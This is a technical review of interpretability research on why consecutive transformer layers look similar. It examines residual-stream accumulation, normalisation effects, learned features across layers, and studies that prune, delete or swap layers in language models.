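The value for equal, unrelated updates follows from the ratio $\ell/m$. Layer $m$ contributes $(1+2+\dots+(m-1))/m=(m-1)/2$ to the sum over pairs, and adding this up over all layers gives $L(L-1)/4$. The denominator is then

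$$1+\frac{2}{L}\cdot\frac{L(L-1)}{4}=\frac{L+1}{2},$$

and the effective depth is

$$F_L=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This is the orthogonal-update reference, the effective depth of a network in which every layer adds something entirely new. It is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64, and it stays below 2 however many layers the network has.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen open language models with 6 to 64 layers, averaging the token vectors in each of 10,000 passages of educational web text. Fifteen models were 21% to 44% below the reference. The table shows seven of the sixteen. Its last column gives the adjacent-layer CKA that equal, unrelated updates would produce, which is the average of $\ell/(\ell+1)$ over the layers.

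| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Adjacent CKA, measured | Adjacent CKA, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 40 | 1.18 | 1.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
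| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Accumulation would therefore produce most of the similarity between neighbouring layers even if their updates were not redundant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured similarity is 0.96, and accumulation alone would produce 0.90.

Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low effective depth as unused depth. Llama's effective depth of 1.47 is less than 5% of its 32 layers, but the reference is only 6% of 32 layers, and that percentage shrinks as networks get deeper. They also note that effective depth misses any work a layer does by rotating the stream, because it is based on CKA.

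### Why most models fall below the reference

Real models differ from the construction in at least three ways that could lower their effective depth. The starting vector stays in the stream, updates vary in size, and updates may resemble one another. Gahtan and colleagues adjusted the reference for each difference in turn.

After Gahtan and colleagues adjusted the reference for each model's measured update sizes, all sixteen models were still 17% to 77% below it. Adding the starting vector changed almost nothing. When they also accounted for the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen models were 3% to 89% above the reference. They conclude that the original gap comes mostly from correlated updates.

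The conclusion is plausible, but the last adjustment is crude. It gives a reference of about 1.04 to 1.08 for fifteen of the sixteen models, barely above the minimum of 1, so it can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of 1.47 and Qwen3.5 4B only 1.09. In six models that Gahtan and colleagues examined, the updates of neighbouring layers were correlated in the sense that they arranged the inputs in similar ways (average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85), but they may still have written to different directions of the residual stream.

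The first token is another possible culprit. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, its vector grows to more than 200 times the usual length, a massive activation that can dominate an average over tokens. Gahtan and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They scaled every token's vector to length 1 before averaging. All sixteen models were then below the reference.
- They removed the direction along which the passages varied most at each layer. Again, all sixteen were below.
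- They used only the second token of each passage. Fifteen were below, and the exception was Pythia 70M, which has six layers.

Gemma 3 12B, the only model above the reference in the original measurement, fell below it with every remedy. The existence of the gap is therefore robust, but its size depends on how it is measured. Scaling the tokens increased Llama's gap from 24% to 41% and narrowed the range of the sixteen gaps from between −17% and 44% to between 30% and 45%. Much of the apparent difference between model families came from a few token vectors with very large norms.

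Models with random weights also have low effective depth. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine of the models with copies that had random weights, and found that effective depth as a share of $L$ differed by at most 0.018. They see this as evidence that the architecture largely sets the scale. But dividing by $L$ obscures changes that are substantial relative to the reference of 1.94. Training raises Llama's effective depth from about 1.1 to 1.5 and lowers Qwen3.5 4B's from about 1.5 to 1.1.

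To test the residual connection's role directly, Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare's plays. They multiplied the residual stream by a constant $\gamma$ before adding each attention or MLP result. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.75 left effective depth about the same, at 1.1. Setting it to 0.25 raised effective depth to 3.2 and cut the adjacent CKA from 0.96 to 0.52, but the model learned only how often each character occurs. The model was tiny, and they trained only two or three copies at each setting, but the result is a clear example of layers that differ greatly from one another without doing anything useful.

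### Update sizes in trained models

Gahtan and colleagues also measured the average length of an update relative to the length of the resulting state in six models. This ratio was 0.54 in a 12-layer model, 0.29 to 0.37 in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 in a 64-layer model. If the updates were perpendicular to the incoming stream, ratios of 0.54 and 0.18 would give cosine similarities of 0.84 and 0.98 between the states before and after an update.

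Equal, unrelated updates produce a similar decline, so the decline doesn't by itself show that layers in deep models do less. With such updates, the ratio at layer $\ell$ is $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which averages 0.47 over 12 layers, 0.31 over 32 and 0.23 over 64. Only the 64-layer model has smaller relative updates than this calculation gives.

*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the size and direction of updates separately for each attention and MLP step in the OPT family of language models. After the first layer, the residual stream was much longer than the update, and the cosine between the two was close to 0, so the formula for one layer predicts a high similarity between input and output. In the largest model, with 175 billion weights, consecutive layers had a cosine of about 0.99 from the second layer on. The similarity was lower at the first layer because its update was large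 relative to its input.

Liu and colleagues used this similarity to speed up inference without assuming that the layers were idle. They found that a model needs only a small part of its attention and MLP weights for any one input. Because the stream changes slowly, a small predictor can use the input to one layer to predict which weights the next layer will need, before that layer has finished running. The largest OPT model ran more than twice as fast with this method as with a leading optimised implementation, with no loss of accuracy.

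The residual connection also accounts for much of the near-perfect linearity that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported between adjacent layers, with scores of about 0.99. A linear map that copies and rescales the input explains a share of the output's variance equal to the squared cosine similarity between the two. If the update is perpendicular to the input and $k$ times as long, this share is $1/(1+k^2)$. With $k=0.1$, the best linear map therefore scores at least 0.99 even if the update is entirely nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found lower scores for the updates alone, which fits this explanation, and they attribute the high original scores partly to the small size of the updates.

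Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded high cosine similarity between consecutive layers. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for a model with 650 million weights and from 41.1 to 42.8 for one with 150 million. The layers' linearity scores fell. They suggest that the models compensated for the reduced variation between layers with more nonlinear processing. The models were small and the gains uneven, with some test scores falling, but the result is evidence against the view that similar layers are a fault to correct.

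### Pre-norm and the curse of depth

A pre-norm layer normalises its input to about the same size at every depth. Layers with similar weights therefore add updates of similar size to the residual stream, which keeps growing. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that, for this reason, the forward signal grows linearly with depth.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates how large an update a late layer needs to overwrite what earlier layers have written. The sum of $L$ independent updates of length 1 has an expected squared length of $L$, so the next layer's update must be about $\sqrt{L}$ long. Training discourages large weights, so the paper suggests that the extra size probably comes from the learned rescaling inside the normalisation step.

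Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes deep layers ineffective. They look at how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. The residual connection passes the change through as it is, and the attention or MLP step adds its own response. Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so this added response shrinks as the stream grows. A deep layer then comes close to an identity map, which returns its input unchanged.

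Their theory assumes that activations and weights are normally distributed and independent. Under these assumptions, the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If growth is exponential, the network's total response to a change in its first layer's input stays below a constant regardless of depth, but if growth is linear, the upper bound on this response increases with depth.

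The stream's growth rate alone doesn't determine how similarity changes with depth. If each layer adds a perpendicular update 30% as long as the current stream, the stream grows exponentially, but the cosine between consecutive layers stays at 0.96. The cosine rises with depth only if the updates shrink relative to the stream, as they do when all updates are the same size.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence that normalisation shapes the curve. They trained two language models with 130 million weights that differed only in where they normalised the stream. The angular distance between layers shrank with depth in the pre-norm model, whereas in the post-norm model the early layers were similar and the later layers became more distinct. They found the same contrast when they deleted layers one at a time.

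As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised copy in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which they call LayerNorm Scaling. It lowered the training loss for models with 130 million to 7 billion weights. The arithmetic of accumulation doesn't explain this improvement, because smaller late updates should by themselves make neighbouring layers more alike. The benefit presumably comes from how the weights develop during training.

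Later work supports the link between high variance and less effective layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of different depths at a fixed width. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective on three measures. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that networks that start shallow and gain layers during training use their later layers more than ordinary networks do. This holds even when both have LayerNorm Scaling, so the scaling doesn't solve the whole problem.

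*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at depths of up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling began to deteriorate beyond 96 layers. Post-norm models, whose late layers stay distinct, failed to train at 192 layers or more.

### A different residual path

If the similarity curve depends on how a network carries its stream forward, then changing that mechanism should change the curve. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, replaced plain addition with a weighted average. Their network keeps several streams side by side, and each layer takes a weighted mix of them as its input. It then updates each stream $s_i$ according to

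$$s_i'=(1-\beta_i)\,s_i+\beta_i F(h),$$

where $h$ is the mixed input, $F(h)$ is the layer's result and $\beta_i$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The network calculates the gate separately for each stream and token.

A weighted average of two vectors can't be longer than the longer of the two, so the streams can't grow by accumulation, however many layers the network has.

The gate largely controls the similarity between consecutive states. If the layer's result is perpendicular to the stream and has the same length, a gate value of 0.1 gives a cosine similarity of 0.99, and a value of 0.8 gives 0.24. In the trained models, most gate values were below 0.1, but a few reached 0.8 or 0.9.

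Zheng and colleagues trained models with 12, 24 and 36 layers on 10 billion tokens. In the pre-norm version, angular distance fell with depth as usual. In a gated model with eight streams, individual streams changed sharply at particular depths, which differed between streams. With 36 layers, the best gated model also had a lower validation loss than the pre-norm model (2.586 versus 2.621).

One of the eight streams hardly changed, with angular distances near zero between almost every pair of layers. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is too little training data or too many streams. Either way, the layers were writing their results to the other seven. A researcher who recorded only the static stream would find almost no change from layer to layer, even though the network predicts text better than its pre-norm counterpart.

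## What the correlations look like in trained networks

In many trained transformers, the similarity between consecutive layers starts fairly high and rises with depth, which is roughly the curve that accumulation alone would produce in any residual network. The exceptions are more informative because the architecture doesn't explain them. Some networks share a design but have different similarity curves, and in others the similarity drops sharply between two neighbouring layers.

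### Llama 3.1 8B, unit by unit

Fernando and Guitchounts took their 1,000 samples, each 100 to 500 characters long, from WikiText-2, a dataset of Wikipedia text. Their 64 recordings give 63 transitions, each with a separate correlation for every unit.

The correlations were above 0.8 from the first layers and rose with depth, as did the cosine similarity of the whole vectors. Most units' activations were small in the early layers, grew with depth, and tended to keep their sign. A preliminary look at a second model, Gemma 2, gave similar results.

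Both measures were higher across attention steps than across MLP steps. If the updates are roughly perpendicular to the stream, this means that attention updates are smaller, relative to the stream, than MLP updates. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference in the same direction for a 40-layer Qwen model. The MLP steps contributed 56% of the final state, the attention steps 44%, and the starting vector less than 0.001%.

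Fernando and Guitchounts also measured the distance between successive states. It was roughly constant in the early layers and grew fastest in the last third of the network. Similarity can rise even as these steps get larger because the states also get longer. For example, if an early state has length 5 and the next update is perpendicular to it with length 1, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.98. If a late state has length 50 and the perpendicular update has length 7, the cosine is 0.99, even though the step is seven times as long.

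### Why the continuity is expected

Each layer adds to the stream's previous value along any axis a researcher chooses, so the old and new values will usually be correlated. Strong unit-level correlations therefore don't require individual units to have a meaning of their own. Fernando and Guitchounts call the correlations unexpected because the architecture gives units no such meaning.

The high values are also unsurprising. If a unit's update is uncorrelated with its current activation, the correlation between its activations before and after the update stays above 0.8 as long as the update's standard deviation is less than three quarters of the activation's. If the stream starts at zero and the updates are equal in size and uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between the states after the second and third updates is already 0.82, and the correlation between consecutive states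 reaches 0.99 by the end of the network.

Fernando and Guitchounts give no correlations for an untrained network, so their results can't show how much of the continuity comes from training. Training may even have reduced it, since Gahtan and colleagues found that this model's layers were less alike on average than those of a copy with random weights.

### Loops and detours

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change from one recording to the next. The paths formed loops, with an average of 10.74 rotations per unit. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average fell to about zero. They compare the loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating but fragile paths in chaotic systems.

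A simpler explanation is that successive updates are unrelated, which would produce a similar number of rotations. In a plot of this kind, the path moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative, so any quantity that rises and falls will circle in one direction. Suppose a random walk has 64 points and independent, normally distributed steps, and the rate of change at each point is calculated from its two neighbours. The path then turns by an average of $\pi/(2\sqrt2)$, or 1.11 radians, at each of its 62 bends, for a total of about 11 rotations. Shuffling the layers breaks the link between an activation and its rate of change, so this control can't distinguish an orbit from a random walk.

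In another experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts tested what happens when a state is moved off its usual path. They found the two directions along which the states varied most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane defined by those directions. They ran the model on the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the state with one of the grid points and followed it through the next 12 recordings.

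States perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned towards their original path more reliably than states perturbed at layer 0 or layer 31. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the network has stable channels that correct errors.

The result is weak evidence for error correction. The experiment used only one sentence. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a state moved there has almost no chance to recover. Each replacement state kept only its position in the plane and took average values in all other directions, so the intervention erased most of the state. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that this may not show how the model would respond to subtler changes, and they propose adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

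### Image networks with and without skip connections

Training data can change the profile even when the architecture stays the same. *Tracing Representation Progression* trained DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 384 units per layer, on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in 10 classes) and on ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). It measured the activations of the class token, which the classifier uses to make its prediction, after subtracting the average activation vector.

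In the network trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers changed their input a lot, while activations in the later layers stayed very similar to one another. In the network trained on ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers throughout the network, and the activations of distant layers were almost orthogonal. Both networks had the same residual connections, so the difference must come from what they learned.

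With standard training on CIFAR-10, the late layers were similar to one another but still improved accuracy on the training images. In another of the paper's experiments, the network's final classifier was applied to each layer's activations to measure how well it could already classify the images from them, and accuracy kept rising until the last layer. This complicates the paper's interpretation of the CIFAR-10 plateau as a sign that the later layers are redundant.

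Both cosine similarity and CKA with the last layer broadly followed this layer-by-layer accuracy. Similarity to the last layer rises steadily, which the paper explains by assuming that each input's activations move in a straight line from the first layer to the last. This assumption isn't necessary, because the correlation with the last layer also rises at every step when the updates are equal in size and unrelated, even though the path then turns at a right angle at each layer.

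The measures no longer agreed in a simpler network from the paper, a nine-layer MLP trained without skip connections to recognise handwritten digits. CKA could be high at layers where the final classifier did badly, whereas cosine similarity still followed accuracy. When the MLP was trained with skip connections, CKA followed accuracy too.

The likely reason is rotation, which CKA ignores. A classifier that separates two classes by the first unit's activation fails on the previous layer's activations if that layer has the same information in its second unit. The comparison shows that high CKA doesn't guarantee that later parts of the network can use a layer's activations without transforming them. It doesn't show that CKA was wrong about the information in those layers, because a new classifier trained on each layer's own activations, as in the tests by Kornblith and colleagues, might have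 separated the classes easily.

The profile also depends on the training objective. The paper's aligned training method applies the final classifier at every layer and penalises errors at all of them, with more weight on the deeper layers. This made the layers more similar to the last one and produced correct predictions at earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, the network needed about 7 of its 12 layers to reach the target training accuracy, compared with all 12 after standard training. Rewarding cosine similarity directly had little effect on similarity or accuracy.

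Making predictions at earlier layers can save computation. On ImageNet, the aligned network ran 1.36 times as fast when it could stop as soon as its prediction was confident enough, and its accuracy was 78.0%. The standard network scored 80.3%, but most images went through all of its layers.

### Smooth and abrupt profiles

Li and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between all pairs of layers in their Qwen model and plotted them as a map, without listing the values. Neighbouring layers were the most similar. The correlation fell slowly with distance in the middle of the network, but the layers before the tenth and the last five layers were more independent.

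The growth of the stream may explain the early part of this pattern. In the same model, the token vectors grew in length by about 32% per layer up to layer 9 and by 8% after that. If updates are perpendicular to the stream, the cosine between two states is the shorter length divided by the longer one. Growth of 32% per layer gives a cosine of 0.76 between neighbouring layers and 0.19 between layers six apart, while growth of 8% gives 0.93 and 0.63. Under this assumption, the change in growth rate is enough to make the early layers look independent and the middle layers look alike.

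Steady accumulation makes late layers more similar, so it does not explain the drop in similarity across the last five layers. Li and colleagues found that the final attention step pushed against the direction of the final state, whereas the earlier steps mostly pushed towards it. This would reduce the similarity at the very end, but not across all five layers.

Two studies of masked diffusion language models show how much profiles can differ within one family. These models start with some or all tokens masked and fill them in over repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 32-layer LLaDA-8B, averaging over 64 passes on each of ten school mathematics problems.

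The mean cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.930, and most values in the middle of the network were above 0.90. The first layer was the one clear exception, changing the starting vectors much more than later layers did. CKA also showed a smooth pattern. The cosine curves were similar for two other sets of problems and for versions of the model with and without instruction training.

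A cosine of 0.930 is compatible with a perpendicular update 40% as long as the stream, so each layer can still add a good deal. Zhong and colleagues don't conclude that the layers do nothing. When they applied the model's output step to intermediate layers, predictions of the final text became much more accurate with depth, including predictions for tokens that were still masked.

Their other argument, that each update points towards the final state, is weaker. They compared each update with the total change still to come, which includes that update, so the cosine would be positive even if the updates were unrelated. With 16 orthogonal updates of equal length left, for example, the cosine between the next one and their sum is 0.25.

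In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, Miele, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a very different profile in a 12-layer masked diffusion model. They calculated linear CKA between all pairs of layers on web text, with one row per token, and averaged it over five masking levels. Similarity was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5 but only 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. From layer 6 on, all layers were almost identical by this measure.

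The table compares their results with the CKA that equal, unrelated updates would produce, starting from zero. The last three rows are averages over pairs of layers.

| Layers compared | Measured CKA | Equal, unrelated updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.938 | 0.80 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.162 | 0.83 |
| Within layers 1–5 | 0.808 | 0.50 |
| Within layers 6–12 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| Between the two groups | 0.060 | 0.35 |

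The drop appeared at layer 6 at every level of masking, and accumulation can't produce it. Something specific happens at that layer, but CKA doesn't show what.

Miele and colleagues conclude that the late layers are highly redundant and act like repeated refinement, so they built a network that replaces the middle layers with one shared block run several times. They initialized this block with the weights of layer 6, then trained the new network further. With few computing steps, its perplexity (lower is better) was 276.0 with the copied weights and 296.8 without them. The copied weights helped, but this doesn't establish that layers 6 to 12 were interchangeable before the extra training.

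### Stages read from a similarity map

Researchers often divide a network into stages using a grid that shows the similarity of every pair of layers, with the layers in order along both sides. A run of similar layers appears as a bright square on the diagonal, and a stage ends where neighbouring layers suddenly become less alike. Researchers then name each square, for example "feature extraction" or "reasoning".

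*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) identifies three stages in this way: feature extraction, compression and specialisation. As a second measurement to support this division, it estimates the best linear map from each layer to the next and counts how many directions the map uses substantially. In GPT-2, which has 768 units per layer, the count dropped from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rose to 756 at layer 11. In RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, the count stayed high throughout.

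Fu and colleagues label layers 3 and 4 of GPT-2 as "syntax analysis" and layers 5 and 6 as the "semantic core", but they took these roles from earlier research. Even if a similarity map shows that layers 3 and 4 belong together, it doesn't establish that they analyse syntax.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* proposes a different set of three stages, in which early layers turn language into abstract concepts, middle layers reason with them, and late layers turn the result back into text. Its main evidence comes from comparing different inputs at the same layer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it compared English questions with their translations into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. The similarity between translations rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the end. The similarity between different questions in one language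 did the reverse.

This is reasonable evidence that the middle layers depend more on a question's meaning than on its language. It is less clear that they are reasoning, because a language-neutral representation of the question's meaning would produce the same plateau.

The paper uses consecutive-layer similarity only to split the middle stage into "active" layers and "idle" layers, whose similarity is above 95%. Layers 23 to 28 are idle in one of its examples. In the orthogonal-update reference, similarity passes 95% at layer 11 and stays there, even though every layer contributes equally. Calling a layer "idle" therefore needs support from experiments that change or delete it.

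Accumulation can also make a group of layers look like a distinct stage. If the layers' updates are equal in size and unrelated, the states after layers 2 and 14 have a correlation of 0.38, while those after layers 20 and 32 have a correlation of 0.79, though both pairs are twelve layers apart. On a map of these correlations, the late layers merge into one large bright area and the early ones look distinct. A colour scale or cut-off can easily make a boundary appear between them, even though the underlying process has none.

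A single direction with very large activations may explain both a sharp boundary, like the one Miele and colleagues found, and the near-perfect similarity after it. Suppose the inputs vary equally along 100 directions, and one layer adds an unrelated direction with 13 times the standard deviation of the others. The layer keeps all the original information, but linear CKA between its input and output is only 0.06. If the next layer keeps the large direction but replaces the other 100 with unrelated ones, CKA between its input and output is above 0.99, even though it changed far more of the stream than the first layer did.

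Such jumps occur in the Qwen model. Li and colleagues found that the vectors of a few tokens in the system prompt suddenly grew at layer 9 because of a very large MLP output, while the vectors of user tokens grew steadily. The jump is close to the boundary at layer 10 in their correlation map, so these few tokens may have sharpened that boundary.

Scaling the token vectors and removing the largest direction, two remedies that Gahtan and colleagues tried, would show whether a boundary depends on such extremes. Comparing the network with an untrained copy would show whether the boundary comes from the architecture. If the boundary remains after both changes and is absent from the untrained copy, it is much better evidence that training has divided the network into stages, although it wouldn't show what each stage does.

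### Following learned features between layers

A single similarity score for a whole layer can't distinguish many small changes from the complete replacement of a few pieces of information. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks individual features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic, which individual units of the residual stream rarely do.

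Balcells and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, using a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features for each of its 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and calculated the Pearson correlation between every feature and every feature in the next layer, more than 6 billion pairs in total. They counted a feature as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer, and as having disappeared if it did not. They counted a feature as newly appeared if no feature in the previous layer correlated with it that strongly.

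A feature for words about panic, for example, persisted through the first several layers with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The layers don't have to recompute the feature for it to persist, because the residual stream carries it forward and the next autoencoder detects it again.

At each layer, however, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared, and the share reached 80% in the later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the whole-vector measures make the later layers look the least active. These results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a stream can keep nearly the same direction while much of its recognisable content changes.

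The size of the turnover depends on the cut-off. Balcells and colleagues adjusted theirs to 0.95 by looking at pairs of features with their automatically written descriptions and judging whether the two meant the same thing. A feature for long number sequences and one for phone numbers in the next layer fall below the cut-off, with a correlation of 0.82. This pair could be read as one feature becoming more specific or as two different features.

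A feature may also seem to disappear because the next autoencoder failed to represent it. Balcells and colleagues tested this by looking for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, but found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged with others. Since the autoencoders were trained separately, they may also have divided the same information into different features, so some of the turnover may come from the autoencoders rather than GPT-2.

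Some new features looked like combinations of features from the previous layer. A layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia was active almost only when two layer-1 features were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. Other features resembled an OR. For example, a layer-2 feature for the word "currently" was almost always active when either of two layer-1 features for current states or events was active.

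Each comparison shows only one direction of the logical relation. The Estonia feature is on only when both earlier features are on, but it might stay off even then. The "currently" feature is on whenever either earlier feature is on, but it might also come on when neither is.

Features could also become more specialised. One feature in layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related feature in layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court.

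To find out whether correlated features affect each other, Balcells and colleagues set one feature to zero and measured how much its counterpart in the next layer changed. They sampled ten pairs from each range of correlation at each pair of layers. The effect was larger on average for more correlated features, but the relationship was weak. The test can miss a real influence when two earlier features can each activate the later one, because zeroing either leaves the other in place. It can also overstate what a layer does, because zeroing a feature that persists in the residual stream removes it from the next layer even if the layer in between did nothing with it.

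## Whether similar layers can be removed, exchanged or compressed

If similar layers are dispensable, a network should still work after a researcher deletes the layers that change the residual stream least. Anyone with the weights can test this prediction. It holds up fairly well for runs of late layers and for multiple-choice questions about facts. Similarity works much worse for identifying the single layers that matter for a given task.

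### Choosing layers by similarity

Men and colleagues ran unlabelled passages from PG19 through each model to calculate every layer's Block Influence (1 minus cosine similarity). They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers, nine of 32 in Llama 2 7B and ten of 40 in Llama 2 13B, without retraining. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the smaller model kept 86% of its original score and the larger one 92%.

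| Benchmark | 7B, full | 7B, pruned | 13B, full | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing a one-sentence summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The averages understate the loss from pruning, because the full model already scored at chance on some benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scored 33% on a test with three possible answers and 50% on one with two, so pruning could hardly lower its scores there. Pruning removed 7% of the 7B model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 39% on HellaSwag. The pruned 13B model's score on BoolQ is about what it would get by always answering "yes". The paper gives that model's MMLU score as 54.7 in the results table but 52.2 in the introduction.

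Gromov and colleagues look for a run of consecutive layers instead of scoring layers separately. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose the number of layers to remove, $n$.
2. For every possible starting layer, measure the angular distance between the state that enters the run of $n$ layers and the state that leaves it.
3. Delete the run with the smallest distance, and feed its input straight to the layer after it.
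4. If necessary, "heal" the network with a short round of fine-tuning on web text, which adjusts a small set of added weights.

With healing, MMLU scores stayed close to the full model's until pruning had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family. Beyond that point they fell abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing. The smallest distances were mostly between deep layers, while runs that included the last layer had some of the largest distances. In the Qwen models, some runs of shallow layers were also unusually similar, which may explain why those models tolerated less pruning.

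The layers that Men and colleagues deleted also formed one continuous run late in each model. In Llama 2 7B, for example, they deleted layers 21 to 29, where the layers are numbered 0 to 31. A rule based on depth alone would therefore choose many of the same layers. Gromov and colleagues tested such a rule by deleting the deepest layers except the very last one. Without fine-tuning after the deletion, accuracy dropped quickly towards chance. With fine-tuning, the rule did nearly as well as the similarity method. Similarity therefore helps to find two layers that can be joined without retraining, but it adds little if the network is fine-tuned afterwards.

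Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, fine-tuned the model to recover performance, and found that deleting layers at random was competitive with choosing them by cosine similarity. When they removed half the layers, the choice mattered again. The fine-tuned model scored 31.2 with cosine similarity and 20.5 with random deletion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning can thus hide a poor choice of layers, so results after fine-tuning at low pruning ratios are weak evidence for any measure of layer importance.

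The last layer is a special case. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Men and colleagues found that almost all of this increase came from losing the MLP step. Removing only the MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only the attention step raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output step, which turns the final state into predictions.

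### Facts, reasoning and fluent text

Gromov and colleagues found that, after healing, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with the number of deleted layers, even through the range where MMLU dropped abruptly. Conversely, Men and colleagues found that perplexity can rise sharply while MMLU hardly changes. When they deleted nine layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with weights rounded to fewer bits, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4. A model answers an MMLU question correctly if it rates the right option above three others, whereas perplexity depends on the probability of every token.

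Pruning hurt reasoning sooner than factual recall. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell with any amount of pruning. One possible reason is that small errors can build up over the many tokens a model generates to solve a mathematics problem. Gromov and colleagues tested this explanation by having the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Its accuracy again stayed flat over a range of pruning ratios, so they concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. This is limited evidence, because even the full model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

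Men and colleagues still suspect that errors build up when a model generates text. Their pruned 7B models did far worse at writing summaries than at answering multiple-choice questions, and scored close to zero on XSum. The two findings are compatible if a chain of reasoning can survive small mistakes that would ruin a summary or a calculation, but neither experiment tests this.

Some of the loss on reasoning tasks also came from the choice of layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B and, in one version, deleted the layers whose removal reduced accuracy least on each task's training questions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, and GSM8K accuracy fell little after two deletions. Pruning by cosine similarity had lowered accuracy on both tasks after fewer deletions. A drop after similarity-based pruning therefore doesn't show that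 a task needs all of a model's layers, because removing different layers may do less harm.

### Deleting or swapping one layer at a time

Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that residual image networks keep working after single layers are deleted, whereas networks without skip connections do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts this result and repeats the experiment on transformers. Deleting the first layer was very damaging, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

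In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) either deleted a layer or ran two neighbouring layers in reverse order. Without fine-tuning, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token. The first and last layers were the most sensitive, and the middle layers the least.

An earlier version of the study, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), describes the experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models in more detail. The experiments compared predictions before and after each change, using a million tokens of text similar to the models' training data. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them. Swapping keeps both layers' updates, although each layer receives a slightly different input. The milder effect suggests that some neighbouring layers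 can work in either order.

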